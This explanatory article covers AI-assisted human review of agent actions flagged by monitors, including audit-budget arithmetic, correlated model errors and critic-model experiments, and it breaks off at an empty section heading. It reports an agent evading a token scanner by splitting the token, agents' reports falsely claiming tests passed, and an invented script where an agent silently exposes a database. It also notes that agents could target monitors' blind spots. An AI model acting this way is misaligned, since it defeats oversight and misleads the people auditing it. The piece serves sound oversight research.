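# AI-assisted human auditing of actions flagged by monitors

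## How a flagged action reaches a human auditor, and what help the auditor gets

In AI-assisted auditing, a person decides whether an AI agent's action was harmful, with help from a second AI model. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Companies run agents on their own code and research, and the agents take far more actions than anyone could read, so automated monitors read them first, and people review only the actions the monitors flag. Even the flagged actions can take more time to review than people have. Developers hope that help from a model will let people review more in the same time, but people may come to miss whatever the model misses.

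### From the agent's action to the auditor's decision

After an AI agent acts, for example by editing a file or running a command, a monitor reads the record of what the agent did and scores how suspicious it is. The monitor is an automated system, usually a language model. The highest-scoring actions go to a human auditor, who decides whether they were harmful. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes this arrangement at frontier AI companies. The monitoring is "offline" because the review happens after the agent has acted. GovAI also notes that there can be further filters between the monitor and the auditor, so some flagged actions may never reach a person. The number left for manual review can be small, about 50 runs a week according to a security blog's account of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

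The auditor may receive one command or a long run of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that makes sense only when the whole run is read. A scanner had blocked an agent from using an authentication token, so the agent split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone. OpenAI's newer monitor reads the whole run, and can pause it and alert a person.

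Developers often have an older or weaker model do the scoring, because the most capable model is the hardest to rule out as working against them, and it might wrongly approve the actions of its own copies. A model they judge unlikely to deliberately work against them is called a trusted model, though it can still make mistakes.

### How to measure an auditor

Suppose an auditor reviews 100 flagged actions, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, is 10%. If the auditor identifies 8 of the 10 harmful actions, the auditor's sensitivity is 80%. If the auditor also calls 9 of the 90 harmless actions harmful, the false-positive rate is 10%. The auditor has then called 17 actions harmful, nearly half of them correctly. If the same auditor reviews 1,000 flagged actions, of which 10 are harmful, the base rate falls to 1%. At the same sensitivity and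 false-positive rate, the auditor calls 8 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones harmful, so only about one in thirteen of those judgments is correct.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a language model, with no person involved, on 81 unsafe and 68 safe agent runs. When the model inspected every action, it caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. When it inspected only the actions picked out by a filter, it caught 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%, using about a third of the compute. More than half the runs in that test were unsafe. If only 1% were, the same rates would make roughly one alarm in fifteen real without the filter and one in nine with it.

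Which version is better at telling harmful runs from harmless ones? The rates alone do not settle it, because anyone can catch more harm by calling more things harmful. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, separates the two. As *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, lays it out, each case yields some amount of evidence, real signals yield more on average than noise, and the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a threshold and answers "yes" above it. People move that threshold according to what a miss or a false alarm will cost them. Their ability to discriminate is the distance between the two averages, for which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula:

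d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate (called sensitivity here), F is the false-positive rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Psychologists use "sensitivity" to mean d′.

The auditor with rates of 80% and 10% has a d′ of about 2.1. If that auditor were told that a single miss would be a scandal, the rates might move to 95% and 32%. The auditor would catch more harm, but d′ would still be about 2.1. The same calculation for the two versions of the language model gives about 2.1 with full inspection and 2.2 with the filter, a gap too small to be meaningful with 149 runs. On this simple model, which assumes that both ranges are normal and equally wide, the filter acts mostly like a stricter threshold. An experiment that reports only that aided auditors caught more harm doesn't show whether the aid sharpened their judgement or just made them quicker to suspect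 harm.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of threshold by using ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. It is the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher suspicion rating than a random harmless one. If an auditor rates two harmful actions 9 and 5, and three harmless ones 7, 4 and 2, the harmful action has the higher rating in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Radiologists use the same measure. *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* scored its readers by how often they rated a diseased case as more suspicious than a normal one.

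### Four kinds of aid

An aid is anything a model produces to help the auditor. The most common aid is a paragraph explaining what the agent did and why it may or may not be harmful. It saves the auditor time working out what unfamiliar code does and what there is to worry about, but the auditor has to trust that the explanation is correct and omits nothing important.

A written explanation can also lead a reviewer to accept an action wrongly. *ReguSim* (2026) gave model reviewers 128 trading orders that a rule engine had rejected. One reviewer, Claude Fable, wrongly accepted 8 when it saw only the rules and the order. When it also saw the trading agent's own rationale, the number rose to 19, and explicit instructions to check brought it down to 2. The other three reviewers showed no clear effect. All four reviewers were models, and the rationale came from the agent under review, so the result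 is only weak evidence about human auditors who read a trusted model's explanation.

A highlighted diff requires less reading. A diff shows the lines that changed between two versions of a file, and ordinary software computes it without judging which changes matter. The model then colours the lines it classifies as suspicious. The auditor can go straight to those lines but has to trust that the others are fine. A diff does not show harm that changed no files, such as a command that sent data elsewhere.

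The auditor needs the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls and their outputs. With a trace, the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct events, but someone has to read it, and it contains only what the logging software captured. In *Efficient Auditing*, the full version caught ten unsafe runs that the filtered one missed. Five got past the filter because the trace recorded each click by element number, without the button's text, so the filter could not identify what the agent had clicked.

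Traces take a long time to read, and a summary is the obvious remedy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, note that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors is overwhelming, while a high-level summary can hide errors of execution. How much a summary leaves out depends on who writes it, and agents' own summaries leave out a lot. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with their session logs and found that the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Much of that is compression, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims. Other gaps are harder to excuse, such as a report claiming that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run. When an agent had departed from its stated plan, its report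 tended to resemble the plan more than what the agent had done.

A trusted model that took no part in the work ought to write a better summary than the agent that did it, but the summary may still be too generous. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the logs supported the agents' claims, then coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model found support for 67% of them, and the human coder found support for 36%.

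Finally, the auditor can question the model. An auditor who does not see why a command was necessary can ask and get an answer in seconds, while searching the trace might take half an hour. The auditor must then either trust each answer or check it. The auditor also has to think of the question, whereas an unprompted explanation can bring up something the auditor had not considered.

### Verdicts and evidence

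Any of these aids can give the auditor a verdict ("this change is safe") or point to something the auditor can check ("line 40 opens the file to all users"). *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this difference explains most of the confusing results on AI explanations, because an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. In the paper's maze example, a person told only that a path exists must either trust the model or solve the maze alone. If the model draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

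Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanation let a person check the model's answer. In all five where it did, the person and the model together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the results after the outcomes were published, so the table supports their hypothesis but is a weak test of it. The table does show that the form of an aid does little to determine whether it helps. Highlighting a path through a maze worked, but highlighting words in a suspected fake review failed because the highlights showed what had influenced the model and gave the reader nothing to verify.

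Fok and Weld mention in passing that a valid path proves a maze has a way through, but an invalid path does not prove that it has none. This asymmetry matters a great deal for auditing. If a model points to a harmful line, the auditor can confirm it in a minute, but no single line shows that the rest of the change is harmless. To establish that nothing else is wrong, the auditor must read everything or trust the model.

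### An invented example: the backup script

The following case is invented. A company asks an agent to speed up its nightly backup script. The agent does so, and makes two further changes that nobody requested. Minus signs mark the old lines and plus signs the new ones:

```
- tar -czf "$DEST/db.tar.gz" "$SRC"
+ tar -I "zstd -T0" -cf "$DEST/db.tar.zst" "$SRC"
- find /var/log/backup-access -mtime +90 -delete
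+ find /var/log/backup-access -mtime +7 -delete
- chmod 600 "$DEST"/db.tar.*
+ chmod 644 "$DEST"/db.tar.*
```

The first pair shows the speed-up, which comes from compressing the data on all processor cores. The second reduces how long the access logs, which record who opened the backups, are kept, from 90 days to 7. The third lets every account on the machine read the archive, which only its owner could read before. Either of the two extra changes could be carelessness, but together they let anyone with an account copy the company's database and leave no record of it after a week.

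Once a monitor flags the edit, a good written explanation would show the auditor that the compression change does what the company asked, while the log and permission changes do not make the backup faster, expose the data and shorten the trail. A highlighted diff would colour the last four lines and leave the first two plain. The trace might run to 44 steps, in which the agent times the old script, tries several compression settings, edits the file and runs it again. The log and permission edits would appear at steps 23 and 31, with no timing test near either, so a patient reader could tell that they had nothing to do with speed. A summary of the same trace might read "optimised and tidied the backup script". If the auditor asked whether the faster backup needed an archive that everyone can read, the answer would be no, with a pointer to the relevant line.

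Now suppose that the explanation mentions only the log change. It describes the new compression, notes that access logs are now kept for 7 days, calls this a probable attempt to save disk space, and suggests contacting the script's owner. The auditor looks up the line, finds it as described, writes to the owner and closes the case, so the permission change goes through.

The auditor checked the explanation and found every factual statement in it true, which if anything made it look more reliable. The other aids offer uneven protection. If the same model did the highlighting, it probably left the permission line unhighlighted. Asking it "is there anything else?" relies on it to notice something it has already missed. A specific question about who can read the archive would likely get a correct answer, but only an auditor who already suspected something would ask it. Reading the bare diff would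 have revealed the problem here, because it is six lines long. With a 600-line diff, the auditor would not have read the rest because they had the explanation.

### Two expectations

Aids may let auditors review more cases within the audit budget, which is the number of auditor hours available in a given period. If an explanation halves the time a case takes, the same people can review twice as many, and they may also notice harm they would have missed alone. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports encouraging results from a related task, in which 71 auditors probed generative AI models for failures. With help from AI agents, the share of their attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each auditor tried a wider range of attacks. A further step would be to replace human auditors with AI. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*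 (2026) describes AI auditors as a possible way to review at scale, if developers can either trust them or design the system to stay safe without that trust.

The opposite expectation is that aids pass the model's blind spots on to the auditor. A blind spot is a type of harmful action that a given model or person reliably fails to notice. If the model in the backup case never notices file permissions, it will write the same reassuring paragraph every time an action widens them, and an auditor with twice as many cases to close has less reason to look past it. Accepting an aid's judgement when it is wrong is called overreliance. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change, which made overreliance possible.

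People are also poor at sensing when to look harder. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily spotted the faulty work when a check visibly failed. When nothing failed on screen, they often missed the defect and were often highly confident. An aid that points to the bad line could supply the missing warning, but if the aid overlooks that line, the auditor still gets no warning.

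## What aids do to a fixed audit budget, and whether models and people share blind spots

Whether the extra cases that an aid makes room for are worth the harm it leads auditors to overlook is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let B be the audit budget in minutes, t the minutes that one audit takes, p the base rate and s the auditor's sensitivity. As long as more flagged actions are waiting than the auditor can reach, the auditor completes B/t audits, comes across (B/t) × p harmful actions, and on average identifies this many of them:

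expected catches = (B/t) × p × s

A hypothetical auditor works 40 hours (2,400 minutes) a week on a queue in which 5% of the flagged actions are harmful. Without help, the auditor takes 30 minutes per audit and has a sensitivity of 60%. In a week they complete 80 audits, which on average include four harmful actions, and they catch 2.4 of those.

With an aid, an audit takes 20 minutes, so the auditor completes 120 audits and comes across six harmful actions. Suppose 30% of harmful actions fall in the aid's blind spot. The aid's explanations reassure the auditor about those actions, so the auditor catches only 10% of them, compared with 80% of the rest. These inputs are illustrative, and those for a real queue could be quite different.

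| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per audit | 30 | 20 |
| Audits per week | 80 | 120 |
| Harmful actions reviewed | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Caught outside the blind spot | 1.68 | 3.36 |
| Caught in the blind spot | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Total caught | 2.40 | 3.54 |

The aid raises total catches by almost half, entirely because the auditor works faster. Average sensitivity falls slightly, to 59%. Catches in the blind spot fall by three quarters, from roughly one every ten days to fewer than one every five weeks. A company that tracked only total catches would see a clear improvement and miss this drop.

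### When an aid pays for itself

If we divide the formula with the aid by the formula without it, the budget and the base rate cancel. The aid pays if

aided sensitivity / unaided sensitivity > aided time / unaided time

In the example the time ratio is two thirds, so the auditor's sensitivity could drop from 60% to 40% before the aid stopped increasing the number of harmful actions caught. If b is the share of harmful actions in the blind spot, aided sensitivity is 0.80 − 0.70b, which falls to 40% when b is about 57%. If b is higher than that, the auditor would catch more harmful actions without the aid, despite working more slowly.

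This test is lenient because it counts every harmful action equally. The aid in the example gains 1.68 catches a week outside the blind spot and loses 0.54 inside it, so it does more good than harm unless blind-spot cases are more than three times as bad as the others. They could easily be that much worse. In the backup script, the explanation left out the change that exposed the database.

The share of harm in the blind spot can also change. There is no reason to expect accidental harm to be concentrated there, but an agent trying to avoid detection would prefer the kinds of harm that the aid overlooks. If all its harmful actions were of those kinds, the aided auditor would catch 0.6 a week, while the unaided auditor would still catch 2.4.

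### When the queue is short

The formula assumes a backlog. Suppose instead that the monitor flags 80 actions a week, which the auditor can get through without help. With the aid, the auditor finishes in 1,600 minutes, with 800 to spare, but catches 2.36 harmful actions, slightly fewer than the 2.4 they would catch alone. The aid is now worth having only if it improves the auditor's judgement, and the blind-spot share at which it starts to reduce the number of harmful actions caught drops from 57% to 29%.

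Some review queues are short. According to the account of Anthropic's risk report, manual review covered about 50 runs a week. One person could read that many in 25 hours at half an hour each, though long runs surely take longer.

The auditor could use the freed minutes to reread a third of the cases without the aid. That would bring the total to about 2.7 if a fresh look catches 60% of the harm that the aided look missed. The 60% is optimistic, since the missed cases are probably the harder ones. The company could instead lower the monitor's threshold and send the auditor 40 more actions. This would catch more harm than rereading if more than about 1.4% of the new actions were harmful and the aid worked as well on them as on the rest.

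### The cost of false alarms

False alarms also use up the budget, because someone has to investigate them. Suppose each investigation takes an hour, and the auditor wrongly calls 10% of harmless actions harmful. This adds 5.7 minutes to the average audit, and weekly catches drop to 2.0 without the aid and 2.8 with it. If the aid also made the auditor more inclined to suspect harm, and the false-positive rate rose to 25%, weekly catches with the aid would fall to 2.1, just above the 2.0 without it.

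A detailed account of how work was done can make a reviewer more suspicious in this way, at least when the reviewer is a model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five model overseers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several criteria. The overseer read customer reviews and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Half the recommendations violated exactly one criterion, and the displayed reviews always included one that revealed the violation.

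The researchers varied the account that came with the recommendation. Some overseers saw none, some a four-step summary, and some a walkthrough of each criterion. The most elaborate version added a claim that one criterion had been rechecked. For bad recommendations, this was the criterion they violated. The paper calls these accounts procedural traces, but they resemble an agent's closing report more than a log, since the researchers wrote them from templates. Half the time, each customer review also included the name of the restaurant it described. The experiment ran everything three times, for a planned total of 4,560 judgements, of which 4,551 were usable.

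The overseers caught 99.3% of the bad recommendations when they saw no account and 100% when they saw the most elaborate one. They also rejected more of the good ones, with false alarms rising from 39% to 60% when the reviews carried no restaurant names. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in threshold, since d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. But with hit rates this close to 100%, d′ depends on a handful of misses, so the experiment could hardly have detected a modest change in discrimination.

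The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rose by about ten points, too little to distinguish from chance. In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's stated objection was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this objection and lowered Qwen3's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, false alarms in the three open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained parameters) still rose as the account grew longer. Qwen3's average confidence was also nearly the same whether it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) or rightly accepted one (94.9).

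Assuming that half of the cases are bad, Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account was worth having only if a miss does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If 5% are bad, the same error rates raise that figure to about 285, because there are many more good cases to reject wrongly.

In the trading-order experiment described earlier, the agent's rationale led one model reviewer to accept more bad orders, so an agent's account can push a reviewer in either direction. A monitor that reads such accounts may fill the audit queue with harmless actions, and an aid that reads them may argue that a harmless action is harmful. The restaurant experiment had no human reviewers, and all its errors were plainly visible, so it doesn't show whether a detailed account can hide a subtler error.

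### When the monitor and the aid are the same model

The calculations so far start from the queue, but what enters the queue depends on what a monitor flags. If the monitor and the aid are the same model, they have the same blind spot. Suppose agents take 100 harmful actions, and 30 of them are of a kind the model tends to miss. As the monitor, it flags 63 of the other 70 but only six of the 30. An auditor who read every flagged action without help would catch, on average, between three and four of those six. With the same model as an aid, the auditor would catch an average of 0.6. The aid can't help with the other 24 of the 30, because they were never flagged for the auditor to read.

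Testing the aid on the queue also makes it look better than it is. Only six of the queue's 69 harmful actions come from the blind spot, so a company that ran this test would conclude that the blind spot covers 9% of harm when it covers 30%. Someone would have to audit a random sample of the actions the monitor did not flag to learn the true figure.

Using one model as both monitor and aid does not have to reduce total catches. In this example the aided auditor catches 51 of the 100 harmful actions. If an unrelated monitor also flagged 69 but drew them evenly from both kinds, the auditor would get more cases that the aid handles badly and would catch about 41. However, the shared model lets through 98% of one kind of harm. That may be tolerable when harm is accidental, but it is dangerous if an agent can learn or guess what the model overlooks.

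Using the same model for the monitor and the aid also causes problems with harmless actions. Many of these actions were flagged because something about them misled the monitor, and the same thing will probably mislead the aid. The auditor then reads a longer version of the monitor's mistake that looks like a second opinion.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using a different model for the aid helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On these questions, the two models chose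 the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% by chance. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

Pairs of models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the authors controlled for company and, where known, architecture. Some overlaps would have been hard to predict. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the authors knew of no public connection between them.

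Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice. A score of 0 means two models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would.

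Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for it. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is marking has no basis for marking the resulting error wrong, and the same would apply to an aid that is related to the agent under review.

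Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers increased with accuracy. These results are correlations from multiple-choice questions, for which similarity is easy to compute.

The models in both studies are now old, but current ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with a known answer. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges by the paper's formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By the same formula, a monitor and an aid with equally correlated errors would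 be equivalent to 1.3 independent judges.

Pairs of one leading model and one small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07, equivalent to nearly 1.9 independent judges. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so the auditor would get a more independent but less accurate opinion. If a developer's monitor is a small trusted model, a much stronger aid would add the most new information, though the strongest models are also the hardest to trust.

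Choosing an aid from another company may reduce shared blind spots, but the evidence is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, found that the pattern of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, found no distinguishable family effect either. Even changing the type of model may not be enough, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of another kind of automated judge.

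In all of these tasks the model answers a set question. An aid also has to notice things nobody has asked about, and different models may overlap less in what they miss when they do that. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in research papers and had six models look for them. The best model, GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors, and the six together found 83.3%. The other five thus caught about two fifths of the errors GPT-5.5 missed, and no model found the remaining sixth of the total. Combining the reviews also combines their false positives, which were among the most common complaints when one of the systems was released to the public.

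A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they could outvote the ones that were right. An auditor might therefore do better to look at what a dissenting model points to, when it can be checked, than to count votes.

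### What people notice and models miss

People might make up for blind spots that models share, if they notice different things from the models. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, compared human reviewers with ChatGPT on 179 proposed changes to open-source software. The human reviewers had written 447 comments asking for improvements. ChatGPT, running GPT-4 Turbo, reviewed the files that those comments concerned and made the same recommendation in 45 cases, or 10%. The figure is 23% including partial matches, in which ChatGPT found the problem but was vague or suggested another fix.

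ChatGPT also wrote 1,189 comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had said. Researchers inspected 292 of these and could not judge 23. They judged 43% of the other 269 meaningful, 25% not meaningful, and the rest generic, such as requests to double-check the change. One meaningful comment identified a bug that the human reviewers had missed, in which the program shortened one list and then saved it over another. ChatGPT missed every mistake that people spotted in the conditions of if-statements.

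Lack of information does not seem to explain the difference. Even when ChatGPT was given the description of the change, all the files it touched and the files those imported, it matched only 4% of the human comments and approved 56% of the changes without raising any issue. It was also asked directly about each of three kinds of problem it had always missed, including faulty conditions and badly chosen function names, and it answered "ok" every time. In the backup example, asking specifically who could read the archive looked like a way around the aid's blind spot, but a model like this one might only give more reassurance.

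Crupi and colleagues expect a model's comments to make reviews longer, because people would still have to do their own inspection and then check the model's points. A fixed budget would then cover fewer audits, so such an aid would have to raise the auditor's sensitivity enough to compensate. If it lengthened a 30-minute audit to 36 minutes, sensitivity would have to rise from 60% to 72% to catch the same number of bad actions.

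GPT-4 Turbo is weak by current standards, but newer tools have done worse on a different kind of file. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code each had access to the whole project, and each found between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,962 concerns raised in earlier reviews. In those reviews, 24.6% of people's concerns were about completeness or factual correctness, compared with 5.4% of AI reviewers' concerns. The AI reviewers commented far more on surface structure.

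*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for 20 computer-architecture papers. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered most of the human reviewers' comments, especially the severe ones, and added 4 to 54 others per paper. One possible reason is that the standards for a research paper are public, while judging whether an instruction is out of date requires knowing the project. The studies also differ in how strictly they matched comments, which may explain part of the gap between their figures.

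A low overlap between a person and a model is hard to interpret without knowing how much two people overlap. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A single AI reviewer made 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and another human made 25.8%, so by that measure the AI differed from a person about as much as a second person did. The AI reviewers were much more like one another than the humans were. On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviewers scored 21% and pairs of humans 3%. A team that already has one AI reviewer would therefore probably gain more variety by adding a person than by adding another model.

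These studies mostly concern ordinary faults. Well over half of the human comments that Crupi and colleagues collected were requests for tidier code, and none of the studies tested deliberate harm. An auditor who judges a tool by whether its comments are sound can also overestimate how many defects it catches. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested code-review tools on changes that each contained a known defect, and the best tools found about a third of the defects. Another tool, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful.

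### Whether auditors keep their own judgement

Overlap studies compare what a person finds with what a model finds, so they cannot show whether a person who has read the model's explanation still notices what they would have noticed alone. In the worked example, reading the explanation lowers the share of harm the auditor catches in the aid's blind spot from 60% to 10%. If that share stayed at 60%, weekly catches would be 4.44 instead of 3.54, and the aid would be worth using however large its blind spot was. There is some reason to doubt that it would stay there, since Crupi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers who started from a model's review looked only where it pointed.

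In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that models' errors had spread to people. On 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro then checked whether the site's human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. They had, but they had also moved towards the truth, and Spiro found no significant influence from the models after controlling for that. This is weak evidence that people keep their own judgement, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated and did not separate forecasters who had consulted a model from those who had not.

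A direct test would have people judge the same cases with and without an aid. The experimenters would need to know where the aid was wrong and score those cases separately, because a gain on the other cases could hide a loss on these.

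## Code review experiments with model-written critiques

Code review comes close to that direct test, because researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many a reviewer reports. In two experiments from 2024, some reviewers received a critique written by a GPT-4 model and others had no help. The critiques helped in OpenAI's experiment, but in the other, run by researchers at two universities, developers who started from a GPT-4 critique found no more of the planted faults than those who worked alone.

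### OpenAI's trained critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT reads a user's request and ChatGPT's answer, then quotes and comments on each passage it marks as faulty. OpenAI intended it to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly and therefore also rewards bugs that raters miss.

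In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so it would also open files in /safedir-old. CriticGPT caught this bug. It also complained that the function could only read files and that its error message might leak information, but the paper calls these other complaints overstated.

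Contractors produced training material by inserting subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describing each bug as though they had found it in a review. OpenAI gave them a critic model to test the bugs on and asked for bugs that the model missed in at least one of three attempts, though it did not strictly enforce this. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. A search procedure then compared 28 candidate critiques for each answer and gave a bonus for every passage quoted. A bigger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also make more false claims.

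The tests used two sets of code. One contained planted bugs that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The other contained natural bugs, taken from answers where an earlier rater had given a low score and described a clear fault. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the natural ones, which a person had already noticed.

The human reviewers were contractors who reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. In the aided condition, the form already contained CriticGPT's critique, and the contractors could delete, reword or add comments. Other contractors then rated four critiques of the same answer side by side without knowing who or what had written them.

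On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the unaided person's 62.8% of the time, and the aided person's critique to the unaided person's 60.4% of the time. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals. At 95%, the ranges would be roughly 58% to 67% and 56% to 65%. Both kinds of critique therefore beat the unaided person's, but the two figures are too close to show which was better. On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to people's more than 80% of the time.

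The 60% figure is based on raters' comparisons of written critiques. The raters did not check whether the reviewers had reached the right decision about the code. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the figure more broadly, as how often people with help "outperform those without help".

OpenAI ran one test of whether critiques improve decisions and found no clear benefit. For each of a set of hard programming-competition problems, McAleese and colleagues paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running either. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices, apparently because the critic couldn't spot the bugs either. The test used an early critic without the search procedure, so the final version might have done better. Still,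 choosing between a good program and a bad one is closer to an auditor's job than writing a critique is.

### What the person added

The critiques contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, meaning they left out clear and severe problems about as often, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them but seldom adding new ones.

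CriticGPT alone can make fewer false claims by writing less, but then it misses more problems. Contractors aided by CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone at the same level of comprehensiveness, so they were telling real problems from invented ones, which is better than applying a stricter threshold. An audit team that spends an hour investigating every alarm would benefit from this filtering.

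Filtering does not catch harm that the aid misses, however. If the critique of the backup script leaves out the permission change, a reviewer who only deletes comments will not add it. A reviewer who deletes many comments will probably also delete some true ones, and false comments can still mislead reviewers. OpenAI reports that its raters sometimes made mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

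People can add more than these contractors did. Yang and colleagues found that people caught a concern the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases where people and AI tools had reviewed the same AI-written instruction file. A form already full of comments may have discouraged the OpenAI contractors from looking for more. They may also have had little to add, since CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than they did.

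Another of OpenAI's experiments resembles a monitor passing cases to an auditor. CriticGPT read a large number of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Part of this gap exists because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group. Nobody independently checked whether the people who agreed with CriticGPT were right.

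McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, which is much like a monitor's task. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Training one model to score code and another to explain its faults may lead them to miss partly different faults, which would reduce the problem of using related models as the monitor and the human auditor's aid.

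### Developers who started from a GPT-4 review

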